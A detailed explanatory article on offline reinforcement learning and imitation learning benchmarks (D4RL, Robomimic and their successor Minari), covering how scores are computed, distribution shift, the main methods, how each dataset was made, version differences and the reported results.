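# D4RL, Robomimic and other simulated benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning

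## What an offline benchmark consists of

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. This normally requires the agent to act a great deal while it learns. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), it can't act during learning and must instead learn a good way of acting from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with a reward attached to every step. This is useful because hospitals and robotics companies already hold large logs, and letting a half-trained program experiment on patients to gather more data would be unsafe. Imitation learning also starts from recordings, but it ignores rewards and reproduces what the demonstrator did.

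An offline benchmark supplies shared recordings for training such methods and a shared simulator for testing the results. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a collection of simulated tasks ranging from walking to driving, and by the end of 2021 other papers were calling it a standard benchmark for offline RL. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Robomimic datasets and code. The datasets show robot arms handling objects, and human operators produced all but two of the main simulated datasets.

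### One result from start to finish

*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) reports a score of 99.5 for its method, TD3+BC, on the D4RL task hopper-medium, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward.

The number starts from a file of a million steps recorded from a partly trained agent ("medium" refers to the agent's skill). Each step is a transition, which records the state $s$ the robot was in, the action $a$ it took, the reward $r$ it got and the next state $s'$. A policy is the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the recordings, whether a person, a script or a trained agent.

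Training uses nothing but this file. The simplest thing to do with it is behavioural cloning (BC), which is ordinary supervised learning with the state as input and the recorded action as the right answer. TD3+BC goes further. It builds on TD3, an online algorithm that trains a policy together with a second network, the critic. The critic's output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return, meaning the sum of rewards, that the agent will collect from state $s$ onwards if it takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. TD3 trains the policy to make $Q$ as large as possible. Fujimoto and Gu had it maximise

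$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2$$

instead, averaged over the recorded pairs of state and action, where $\pi(s)$ is the action the policy would choose. The first term favours actions with high estimates and the second penalises any departure from the recorded action. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance, and it includes a division by the average size of $Q$, so that a task with large rewards does not drown out the second term.

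Fujimoto and Gu trained the policy for a million steps. Every 5,000 steps, they tested the current version (a checkpoint) in the simulator for ten rollouts, each running from a starting state to the end of the attempt. They averaged the last ten of these evaluations and ran the whole procedure with five seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices of a run. The entry in their table, 99.5 ± 1.0, is therefore based on 500 rollouts, and the second figure is the standard deviation between seeds. Scores use D4RL's scale, on which 0 matches the return of an agent acting at random and 100 that of a reference expert.

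That score means little without others to compare it with. BC, which simply copies the recorded actions, scored only 30.0 on the same file, while TD3+BC learned to hop nearly as well as an expert from a middling agent's recordings. The advantage almost vanishes on a random agent's recordings (11.0 against 9.5), and copying an expert's recordings already worked so well that there was hardly anything left to gain (112.2 against 111.5). How much a method improves on copying depends heavily on who made the recordings.

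A Robomimic result is produced in the same way, but the score is a success rate, the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. For policies that read exact object positions, Mandlekar and colleagues tested 40 checkpoints in each training run with 50 rollouts each. The total of 2,000 rollouts per run is the same as Fujimoto and Gu's (200 checkpoints with ten rollouts each). But Mandlekar and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, averaged over three seeds, rather than an average over the end of training.

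### Why fixed data is hard to learn from

Suppose the recordings come from a cart that always turned left at a certain junction, and that turning left there was worth 5 in future reward. The critic still outputs a value for turning right, say 8, because a neural network outputs a number for any input. But turning right actually leads to a wall and is worth 0.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train the critic towards the target

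$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

in which $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards and the maximum runs over all actions available in the next state. Take the step that leads up to the junction, with $r = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its target is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, when it ought to be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The error has travelled one step back, and further rounds of training carry it further. An online agent would turn right, hit the wall and bring the 8 down. Offline, no recorded transition contains a right turn, so no update ever compares the 8 with a real outcome.

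The underlying mismatch is called distribution shift. The policy being trained chooses actions, and later reaches states, in different proportions from the behaviour policy. The maximum in the target worsens the problem because, among many untried actions, it tends to select the one whose value the critic overestimates most.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how severe this is in practice. They trained two agents on Hopper at the same time, with the same algorithm (DDPG, a forerunner of TD3) and the same growing store of transitions. One agent collected the data and the other only learned from it. The passive learner did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. A passive learner given a million transitions from an expert soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, because the critic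 assigned them higher values. Fujimoto et al. write that the error "will never be corrected" in this setting.

More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), reproduces an experiment in which a standard online algorithm trains on fixed data. The return rises and then collapses as training continues, and a larger dataset does not generally prevent the collapse. The composition of the data matters more. If the behaviour policy acted uniformly at random, every action has some chance of appearing in the dataset, and standard algorithms can do well. Similarly, when Fujimoto and Gu removed the cloning term from TD3+BC, performance fell badly except on some of the random datasets.

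Behavioural cloning has no critic, so it avoids the false 8, but it is still subject to distribution shift. A cloned policy makes a small mistake, lands in a state that the demonstrator never visited, and has no recorded action to copy there. In the standard bound, given by Levine and colleagues, the expected number of mistakes in a rollout of $H$ steps can grow as $H^2\epsilon$ if the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data. If an expert could also label the states that the policy reaches, the growth would be only $H\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error probability of 0.001, these rates give 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes respectively, ignoring constants.

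### The methods in brief

The same ten methods recur in results on these suites. The first three use imitation learning, and most of the others include some way to stop the policy from exploiting bad value estimates.

- BC trains a policy to output the recorded action for each recorded observation.
- BC-RNN is BC with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier observations from one step to the next.
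- Diffusion Policy, an imitation method from 2023, produces a short sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages.
- BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning), the remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, trains a generative model to suggest actions like those in the data and picks the suggestion with the highest estimated value.
- CQL (conservative Q-learning), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), pushes down the estimates for actions the policy favours and pushes up those for recorded actions, so that the policy's estimated value errs on the low side.
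- IQL (implicit Q-learning), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never queries the critic about an unrecorded action, and estimates how good the best recorded actions are by giving high values extra weight in a regression.
- TD3+BC adds the cloning penalty described above to an online algorithm.
- ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is TD3+BC with a set of design choices that had appeared in later work.
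- Decision Transformer, in the description of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats the problem as sequence prediction: given the return still wanted and the states and actions so far, the model predicts the next action.
- Model-based methods learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and then plan with that prediction or generate artificial transitions from it.

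A policy kept close to the data cannot be much better than whoever produced the data, while one allowed to stray further is more exposed to the critic's errors. In TD3+BC, a single setting controls this trade-off. Fujimoto and Gu found almost no difference between values of 2 and 3, but on some tasks performance began to fall at 1, where imitation dominates, and at 4, where the critic does. They found this by trying each value in a simulator, which someone with only logged data could not do.

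### Why the tests run in a simulator

Fu and colleagues accept that an offline method would ideally be tested on the real system, and they call simulation a compromise. They reason that a new policy may take actions that the recordings don't contain, so the recordings don't directly show how well it would perform. That leaves two ways to measure its real-world performance.

One way to evaluate a policy is to run it, but a physical set-up is hard to standardise and share with other groups. Fu (2020), in a blog article also titled *D4RL*, adds that most research labs lack the means to try a driving policy on a real vehicle. Testing is slow even on an indoor robot arm, so when Mandlekar and colleagues moved their Robomimic experiments from the simulator to a physical arm, they tested only the final checkpoint, with 30 rollouts.

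The other way is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from logs that a different policy produced. A common technique weights each recorded trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This ratio is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the trajectory gets a weight of $2^{20}$, roughly a million, and a handful of trajectories then determine the whole estimate. Fu and colleagues cite a 2017 contest in which the advertising company Criteo supplied an exceptionally large log of ad placements. The estimates varied so much that the differences between the top entries and the baseline were not statistically significant. Choosing an advertisement is also a single decision, whereas a robot task requires hundreds in sequence.

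The argument for simulators is convincing against the alternatives available in 2020. A simulator gives every group the same test at almost no cost, and researchers can measure a policy more precisely by running more episodes. But the results measure the policy's performance only in that simulator, and the choice to use simulators also limited which problems D4RL could include. Fu and colleagues left out recommender systems, one of the most obvious uses of logged data, because the existing simulators relied on stylised models of users that the research community had not yet examined thoroughly.

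Offline RL is meant for situations in which nobody can test a policy before using it, but a simulator lets researchers test as many as they like. Earlier papers had used the simulator to tune their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. The D4RL paper warns that this leads to over-optimistic expectations of a system that has to work truly offline, so it sets some tasks aside for tuning and others for the final measurement.

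### What researchers used before

Before 2020, offline RL researchers typically made their own data. They took a familiar online task such as Hopper, trained an agent on it, and recorded the agent at some stage between random and expert. Fujimoto and colleagues did this in their passive-learner experiments. Two papers could therefore use the same task but train on different recordings, and there was no agreed procedure for testing the results.

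The data were also narrow. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), an early attempt at a common comparison, used Atari video games and found that when all the data came from a single behaviour policy, even algorithms designed for fixed data failed to beat that policy. For the robot-control datasets of the time, by contrast, Fu and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which simple baselines did about as well as newly proposed algorithms, so the tests could not distinguish between them.

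DeepMind's *RL Unplugged*, released in the same year as D4RL, addressed the lack of common rules by offering shared datasets with a single programming interface, a fixed evaluation protocol and reference results. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a study of how the choice of tasks affects rankings, counts 46 games in the Atari part and nine tasks in one of the control parts. The suite also includes harder locomotion problems, some with camera input. Fu and colleagues call it an important contribution but object that its recordings still come from the training runs of online agents. Real-world logs seldom come from such runs. D4RL kept some of this training data so that results would stay comparable with earlier papers, and added recordings from human demonstrators and hand-written controllers.

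## D4RL: the tasks and how the data were made

Fu and colleagues list 42 datasets in seven domains, each a family of tasks in one kind of simulated world. They built the two maze domains and adapted the other five from existing work. Often, several datasets cover the same task in the same simulator but differ in the quality or origin of their recordings.

| Domain | What the policy controls | What earns reward | Who or what produced the data | Transitions per dataset |
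|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Acceleration of a ball in a flat maze | Being close to a fixed goal | Route planner with a simple controller | 1, 2 and 4 million (small, medium and large maze) |
| AntMaze | Eight joints of a four-legged robot in mazes of the same layout | Reaching the goal | The same planner, directing a trained walking policy | 1 million |
| Gym-MuJoCo | Joint torques of Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d | Moving forward | Agents at different stages of training | 1 million (random, medium, expert); 2 million (medium-expert); 100,930 to 200,920 (medium-replay) |
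| Adroit | A robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom | Completing the task with a pen, door, hammer or ball | People, a trained agent, and an imitator of the people | 5,000 to 11,310 (human); 500,000 for the pen and 1 million for the rest (cloned, expert) |
| FrankaKitchen | A robot arm with nine degrees of freedom | Each target subtask completed, up to four | People | 3,680 (complete); 136,950 (partial, mixed) |
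| Flow | Self-driving cars among simulated traffic | Keeping traffic flowing | A formula for human driving, or random accelerations | 1 million |
| CARLA | Throttle, steering and brake of a car, from camera images | Following a lane or navigating a town (the paper gives no formula) | Hand-written driving programs | 100,000 (lane); 2 million (town) |

Fu and colleagues chose these domains to reproduce features of real logs that earlier benchmarks mostly lacked. Real data are often narrow, because a fixed program or a practised person does much the same thing every time. They are also often undirected, because whoever produced them was pursuing some other goal. Rewards may be sparse, arriving only at the end of a long task. The behaviour policy may rely on memory or on abilities that the learned policy doesn't have. Fu and colleagues also wanted the tasks to range in difficulty from ones that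 methods of the time could solve to ones that none of them could.

### The mazes and stitching

To make the Maze2D data, a planner picked a random goal and plotted waypoints towards it, and a controller pushed the ball from one waypoint to the next. When the ball arrived, the planner picked another goal, and this continued for at least a million steps. In the test, the ball starts somewhere random and has to reach one fixed goal. According to *Diffusion Forcing* (2024), which uses all three mazes, the reward is 1 when the ball is within 0.5 units of that goal and 0 otherwise. The recordings cover the maze thoroughly, but hardly any of them show the journey required in the test.

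They do contain its parts. Fu and colleagues use the word stitching for combining pieces of different recordings into a route that no single recording contains. Suppose one recording runs from A through a point M to B and earns nothing. Another runs from B through N to C, where the agent collects a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, the critic learns these values, working backwards:

- moving from N to C is worth 1;
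- moving from B to N is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9;
- moving from M to B is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81;
- moving from A to M is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

Both recordings pass through B, so the reward in the second recording also raises the values of states in the first. A policy that follows the highest values therefore travels from A to C. Every step of the route is in the data, so the critic never has to estimate the value of an untried action.

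In this bare example, behavioural cloning would also get from A to C, since the only recorded move out of B leads towards C. The difference appears if the first recording carries on from B to a dead end, D. At B, the data then contain one move towards D and one towards C, and cloning has no reason to prefer either. Keeping only the successful recordings doesn't help, because that discards the one recording that starts at A. The critic assigns 0 to the move towards D and 0.9 to the move towards N, and the choice is easy. (Whether the D4RL mazes really demand this is less certain: *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) observes that the direction of travel in the original data depends largely on location.)

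Fu and colleagues also describe the behaviour in the maze data as non-Markovian, because the controller's actions depend on a stored waypoint as well as the ball's current state. It may push the ball left at a junction on one pass and right on the next, from the same position at the same speed. A policy that takes only position and speed as input can't reproduce this, and one trained to minimise squared error would output the average of the two pushes, which may point at a wall. Non-Markovian data also undermine off-policy evaluation by probability ratios, since the usual calculation assumes that each recorded action depended only on the current state. Logs of human behaviour are likely to have the same property, because people also act on plans that no sensor records.

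AntMaze replaces the ball with the "Ant", a four-legged robot that has to walk through the maze. Fu and colleagues first trained a policy to walk to nearby targets, then used the planner to give it waypoints. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and has at most 700 steps in the smallest maze and 1,000 in the others. A rollout therefore returns either 0 or 1. An online agent might never find a reward this rare. The offline data include arrivals at goals, so the remaining difficulty is to work out which of several hundred earlier steps mattered.

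Fu and colleagues chose the ant's start and goal in three ways. In the basic dataset for the smallest maze, called umaze, the ant always walks from a fixed start to a specific goal. In the "diverse" datasets, both start and goal are random. In the "play" datasets, which exist for the medium and large mazes, they picked both by hand, and the goals don't necessarily include the one used in the test.

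*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, a 2023 paper on learning from preferences, reports a bug in the official AntMaze code. The datasets are built for a new random goal in each episode, but the test environment always uses the same one. The best behaviour according to the data is therefore to sweep quickly past all the candidate goals, while in the test it is better to walk directly to the single real one. The paper left AntMaze out of its main results for this reason, but the domain remains one of the most widely used parts of D4RL.

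### Five grades of locomotion data

The Gym-MuJoCo domain is named after Gym, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning tasks, and MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Walker2d is a two-legged counterpart of Hopper. HalfCheetah is a running robot that earns reward for distance covered forwards and loses it for moving backwards (*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, 2023). All three robots move in a vertical plane. They receive reward throughout the run, so their tasks are much less demanding than AntMaze in that respect.

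Fu and colleagues trained agents online with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, and saved copies along the way. The names of the datasets refer to stages of this training:

- **random**: a million steps from a policy with random initial weights, before any training;
- **medium**: a million steps from one partly trained agent, after its training stopped early;
- **medium-replay**: every step that the agent took during training up to the point at which it reached the medium level;
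- **medium-expert**: equal amounts of medium and expert data, two million steps in total;
- **expert**: a million steps from a fully trained agent.

It is easy to misread "medium-replay" as a replay of the medium agent. The medium file shows a single fixed policy, over and over. The replay file shows an agent learning, so it contains all the early falls and a much wider variety of actions, in far fewer steps. Medium-expert tests something else again. A method that stays close to the average of its data is likely to do badly when half the data are mediocre, whereas one that can tell the halves apart should perform like the expert. (Fu and colleagues' text also allows random actions as the weaker half, but *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) describes the medium-expert files as a 50-50 mix of medium and expert.)

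*Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restricts its experiments to this domain because it is the only one in D4RL with all five grades of data for every task. A researcher can therefore change only the data while keeping the robot and the reward fixed. The drawback is that the data are less realistic, since artificial agents produced all the recordings, much as they did before D4RL.

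### Human demonstrations

In Adroit, a simulated hand twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers in a nail or moves a ball to a target. The "human" dataset for each task contains only 25 demonstrations. The door demonstrations total 6,729 steps, while the "expert" dataset for the same task has a million, collected by an agent that started from the demonstrations and improved through online reinforcement learning. Across the four tasks, the expert datasets are roughly 90 to 150 times larger than the human ones. The human datasets represent a common practical situation, in which somebody has recorded a few careful demonstrations of a difficult skill and has little other data. They cover a narrow range of behavior, the reward is sparse, and the actions come from a person rather than a neural network.

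To make the "cloned" datasets, Fu and colleagues trained an imitation policy on the demonstrations, as a practitioner might, ran it to collect more data, and mixed the result with the demonstrations in equal parts. Taken literally, this means that half of the million steps in hammer-cloned are the same 11,310 human steps repeated about 44 times. The exact recipe is hard to check because D4RL's *Dataset Reproducibility Guide*, which gives the commands for making most of the datasets, has only "TODO" in the entry for the cloned ones.

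Adding data from an imitator does not necessarily improve a dataset's quality. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* puts the performance level of both the human and the cloned pen datasets at 70 to 90 on D4RL's scale, but that of the door and hammer datasets below 10.

In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm has to open a microwave, move a kettle, switch on a light and slide open a cabinet. People recorded the demonstrations for an earlier project, and often had the robot do other things in the kitchen as well. The "complete" dataset contains only demonstrations that perform all four target subtasks in order. In "partial", the robot also performs unrelated subtasks, but some parts of the data solve the whole task. In "mixed", no trajectory solves the whole task, so the policy has to combine parts of different trajectories.

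*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2023) distinguishes filtering, which means finding the good behaviour among the bad, from compositionality, its term for stitching. Filtering is enough for the partial dataset, but the mixed dataset requires stitching. Stitching is also harder here than in a flat maze. Two recordings of a ball may well pass through almost the same position and speed, but two recordings of an arm and several movable objects rarely match so closely, so the method has to generalise to configurations it has never seen.

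### Traffic and driving

The remaining two domains are the closest in D4RL to the applications that motivate offline RL. In Flow, the policy controls autonomous vehicles on a ring road or at a merge to keep all the traffic moving. Half the data come from the intelligent driver model, a mathematical description of how people follow the car in front, and half from vehicles that accelerate at random.

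CARLA is a detailed driving simulator. The policy receives 48 × 48-pixel images from the driver's position and must either follow a figure-of-eight road or find its way through a small town. In the town recordings, a hand-written program keeps the car in its lane and turns at random at each junction. These recordings are undirected, like the maze data, but here the full state can't be determined from a single camera image.

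### The results in 2020

Fu and colleagues trained nine offline methods on every dataset, mostly with default settings, and averaged the scores over three seeds. The methods included BC, BCQ, CQL and offline SAC, which is the ordinary online algorithm trained on fixed data with no protection against distribution shift. The table shows some of the scores on D4RL's scale, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

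| Dataset | BC | Offline SAC | CQL | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 36.1 | −4.3 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| relocate-expert (Adroit, ball) | 101.3 | −0.3 | 95.0 | 101.3 |
| relocate-human (Adroit, ball) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| maze2d-umaze | 3.8 | 88.2 | 5.7 | 88.2 |
| maze2d-large | 5.0 | −1.9 | 12.5 | 40.6 |
| antmaze-umaze | 65.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 78.9 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
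| antmaze-large-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| kitchen-complete | 33.8 | 15.0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| kitchen-mixed | 47.5 | 2.5 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| carla-lane | 31.8 | 0.1 | 20.9 | 31.8 |
| carla-town | −1.8 | −1.8 | −2.6 | 1.9 |

The methods did best on data from trained agents. They could match an expert agent's performance and improve on a mediocre agent's, which is unsurprising, since researchers had developed most of the methods on this kind of data. The contrast with human data was largest on Adroit's ball task, where BC scored 101.3 on the trained agent's million steps and no method scored above 0.2 on the 25 human demonstrations.

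Mixed data was also hard to learn from. Half of the medium-expert file for HalfCheetah came from an expert, but BC trained on it scored 35.8, no better than when trained on the medium file alone. CQL benefited somewhat from the expert half, and its score rose from 44.4 to 62.4.

Six of the nine entries scored zero on all four datasets for the medium and large AntMaze mazes, and only CQL exceeded 10 on any of them. Fu and colleagues argued that the tasks were solvable because the recordings cross every corridor several times and the planner was the same as in Maze2D, which they described as solvable by most methods. Their own table hardly supports that description of Maze2D. In its smallest maze, offline SAC scored 88.2 and no other method scored more than 12.8. Perhaps the data covered the maze so densely that SAC had few chances to go wrong even without safeguards, while the other methods'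 safeguards held them back, but the paper did not test this. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) later gave better evidence that AntMaze is solvable, reporting scores of at least 83.4 on each of the six datasets.

The kitchen results don't follow the intended order of difficulty either. Fu and colleagues expected the complete dataset to be easy for imitation and the mixed one to require the most generalisation, yet BC scored higher on mixed. One reason may be that mixed has 37 times as many steps. Another is that each completed subtask adds to the score. A policy that reliably completes two of the four subtasks gets 50 without ever completing the full sequence, so a respectable score on kitchen-mixed is not in itself evidence of stitching.

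Every method failed on CARLA's town task, including SAC trained online in the simulator, which scored 1.4. On the easier lane task, behavioral cloning beat everything else. In Flow, all nine entries scored above 100 on the merge road with data from the driver model. The "expert" score of 100 there comes from the hand-written controller that made the data, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds.

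### What later papers kept

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) notes that most later evaluations use the mazes, the locomotion tasks, Adroit and FrankaKitchen and omit Flow and CARLA. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that took over maintenance of the D4RL code, writes that Flow "was never really used" and that its original authors don't consider it especially valuable. Other possible reasons are that both driving domains need separate software, that the full CARLA town dataset takes more than 30 GB of memory, and that a task on which every method scores about zero is little use for comparing methods. The omitted domains are the furthest from laboratory robotics and include the suite's only camera images.

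Some of the surviving tasks are still unsolved. *ReBRAC-v2* compares nine methods on the human data for Adroit's ball task, and the best scores 0.3.

### Dataset versions

D4RL dataset names end in a version number, as in hopper-medium-v2. Each domain has its own numbering, so "v1" doesn't refer to one revision of the whole suite. Recent papers use v1 of Maze2D and Adroit, v2 of AntMaze and v0 of FrankaKitchen.

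The locomotion data exist as v0, v1 and v2, and the differences between these versions have caused the most confusion. According to the project's update log, v2 fixed the performance of Hopper and the fields that store the simulator's exact joint positions and velocities. The log has no entry for v1. The medium-replay datasets also grew. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists medium-replay v2 at 202,000 steps for HalfCheetah, 402,000 for Hopper and 302,000 for Walker2d. These are twice the sizes given in the D4RL paper for HalfCheetah and Hopper, and three times the size for Walker2d.

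The same method can therefore score differently on different versions of a dataset. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) found that most papers used v0 and some used v2, without always saying which, and that this explained some of the conflicting results. For example, the original Decision Transformer paper compared its own scores on v2 with CQL's published scores on v0, as *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

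### The move to Minari

D4RL's datasets depend on old, unmaintained versions of Gym and of the software that connects Python to MuJoCo. *Announcing Minari* (2023) described the Farama Foundation's plan to retire D4RL in favour of Minari, a library with a common format for recorded behaviour. A Minari dataset can store its environment's specification, the random seeds and the required software versions, so that other people can rebuild the environment and regenerate the data. These details matter because even a small change in the simulator's arithmetic can make the same policy follow a different trajectory.

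Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, describe the collection that replaces D4RL. It has 31 datasets, without Flow or CARLA, and they are "not bit-identical" to the originals. How far they differ depends on the domain:

- For Adroit, Farama Foundation's *minari dataset generation scripts* convert the existing D4RL v1 files to the new format, so the recordings themselves carry over.
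- The partial and mixed kitchen datasets have 156,560 steps each, up from 136,950. Younis and colleagues' description swaps the two, but Farama Foundation's *Partial*, the documentation page for the dataset, agrees with the D4RL paper that partial contains complete solutions.
- Point Maze, the successor to Maze2D, tells the policy which goal to reach and uses different reference returns, so its scores are not comparable with Maze2D's.
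- AntMaze has new recordings, from a new implementation of the maze and a new planner.
- The locomotion data are an entirely separate collection with the grades simple, medium and expert. The experts are stronger than D4RL's, by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d, so a score of 100 stands for a higher return.

The changes to AntMaze are large enough to affect conclusions about methods. BC scored 0 on the original antmaze-large-play and scores 20.0 on the Minari version. In the smallest maze, its score rises from 65.0 to 97.7, so a more sophisticated method can hardly improve on it. Younis and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which raises all their scores somewhat, but they warn that BC does better on the new data than the old, particularly in the large mazes.

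Both collections are in use. Omi and colleagues chose Minari for their 160,000 training runs because it is the maintained version, while *ReBRAC-v2* and Zhang and colleagues used the D4RL datasets in the same year. "AntMaze" in a 2026 paper can therefore refer to either of two sets of recordings, and plain copying gives very different results on them.

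## Robomimic: the tasks and the skill of the demonstrators

D4RL has little human data, with only 25 demonstrations for each Adroit task. Robomimic has 200 or 300 human demonstrations of each task and, for most tasks, a record of each operator's skill. Researchers can therefore keep the task fixed and change only the demonstrator.

### The five simulated tasks

The robot is a Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The policy outputs seven numbers 20 times a second. Three give how far the gripper should move along each axis from its current position, three form a vector whose direction is the axis of the gripper's rotation and whose length is the angle, and the last opens or closes the fingers. A separate controller converts these commands into joint torques 500 times a second. The Transport task uses two arms, so its policy outputs 14 numbers.

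The 2021 results in this section come from policies with low-dimensional observations. Each observation contains nine numbers per arm, for the gripper's position, orientation and fingers, plus the exact positions and orientations of the objects.

| Task | What the robot must do | What varies at the start | Numbers describing the objects | Time limit in steps (proficient / multi-human data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
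| Lift | Pick up a small cube | Rotation of the cube, and its position in a small square | 10 | 400 / 500 |
| Can | Move a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one | Rotation of the can, and its position anywhere in the large bin | 14 | 400 / 500 |
| Square | Pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod | Rotation of the nut, and its position in a square region | 14 | 400 / 500 |
| Transport | Move a hammer from a closed container to a bin on another shelf, using two arms | Positions of the bins, lid, hammer and a piece of rubbish; rotation of the last two | 41 | 700 / 1,100 |
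| Tool Hang | Fit a hook into a base and hang a wrench on it | Position and rotation of the hook and wrench | 44 | 700 / no data |

Can is harder than Lift because a can is more difficult to grasp than a cube, and the robot also has to place it. Square also requires precision, and *Drifting Field Policy* (2026) puts the nut's tolerance at less than a centimetre. In Transport, one arm takes the hammer out of its container while the other clears the rubbish from the target bin. The first arm then hands over the hammer, and the second puts it in the bin. Tool Hang is the hardest because each of its stages requires precise movements with a lot of rotation.

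The longer tasks are also harder because Robomimic, unlike FrankaKitchen, gives no partial credit. A policy that completes each of four stages 90% of the time finishes the whole task 66% of the time. The time limits are fairly generous. Mandlekar and colleagues set them from the average length of the demonstrations, and 400 steps is 20 seconds.

### Three sources of data

For the machine-generated datasets, Mandlekar and colleagues trained agents with SAC, the same online algorithm that Fu and colleagues used for D4RL's locomotion data. They saved five agents on Lift and 13 on Can at regular intervals during training, and recorded 300 rollouts of 150 steps from each, for a total of 1,500 rollouts on Lift and 3,900 on Can. Most of the saved agents never succeeded, while the last few succeeded 70 to 80% of the time. The other three tasks have no machine-generated datasets because SAC couldn't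 solve them even after substantial tuning.

The human operators used RoboTurk, a remote-control system, to steer the simulated arm with a smartphone while watching a video stream in a web browser. A single experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations for each of the proficient-human datasets except Transport, which needs two people. The paper gives the size of the Transport dataset as 200 in one place and 300 in another. The lower figure appears to be correct, because robomimic's documentation lists 200 for every proficient-human dataset, and the copy that TensorFlow distributes contains 200 Transport demonstrations by two proficient operators working together.

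For the multi-human datasets, six operators recorded 50 demonstrations each. Mandlekar and colleagues describe two of them as "better" (experienced), two as "okay" (adequate) and two as "worse" (inexperienced). Transport instead has 50 demonstrations from each of six pairings, such as better with better or worse with okay. Tool Hang has no multi-human dataset.

All of these human demonstrations succeed, so a "worse" operator is one who takes longer to complete the task. Mandlekar and colleagues use demonstration length as a proxy for skill. The table gives the average number of steps per demonstration.

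| Operators | Lift | Can | Square | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | 48 | 116 | 151 | 469 |
| Better | 72 | 143 | 185 | 461 |
| Okay | 94 | 181 | 265 | 636 |
| Worse | 145 | 304 | 357 | 778 |

On Can, the better operators needed about 7 seconds and the worse ones about 15. Some of the extra time comes from mistakes such as missed grasps, but the worse operators are also slower when nothing goes wrong. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* that even in Square demonstrations where the operator needed only one grasp, the worse operators took 1.74 times as long to get from the grasp to the rod. Pauses explain little of the difference. Over whole demonstrations, the worse operators took 1.93 times as long as the better ones, and removing the moments when the gripper was almost still reduced this ratio only to 1.81.

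### The results in 2021

Mandlekar and colleagues compared six methods, five of which appear below. The new one, IRIS, splits the work between two levels. The upper level generates several situations the robot could soon reach and uses a critic to choose the most promising. The lower level, a recurrent network trained by imitation, then steers the robot towards it. The sixth method, hierarchical behavioural cloning (HBC), is IRIS without the critic. Scores are the success rates, in per cent, of each run's best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds.

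| Dataset | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Can, machine | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 48.0 |
| Lift, proficient | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| Can, proficient | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 | 100.0 |
| Square, proficient | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 78.7 |
| Transport, proficient | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
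| Tool Hang, proficient | 29.3 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| Lift, multi-human | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 100.0 |
| Can, multi-human | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 | 92.7 |
| Square, multi-human | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 | 52.7 |
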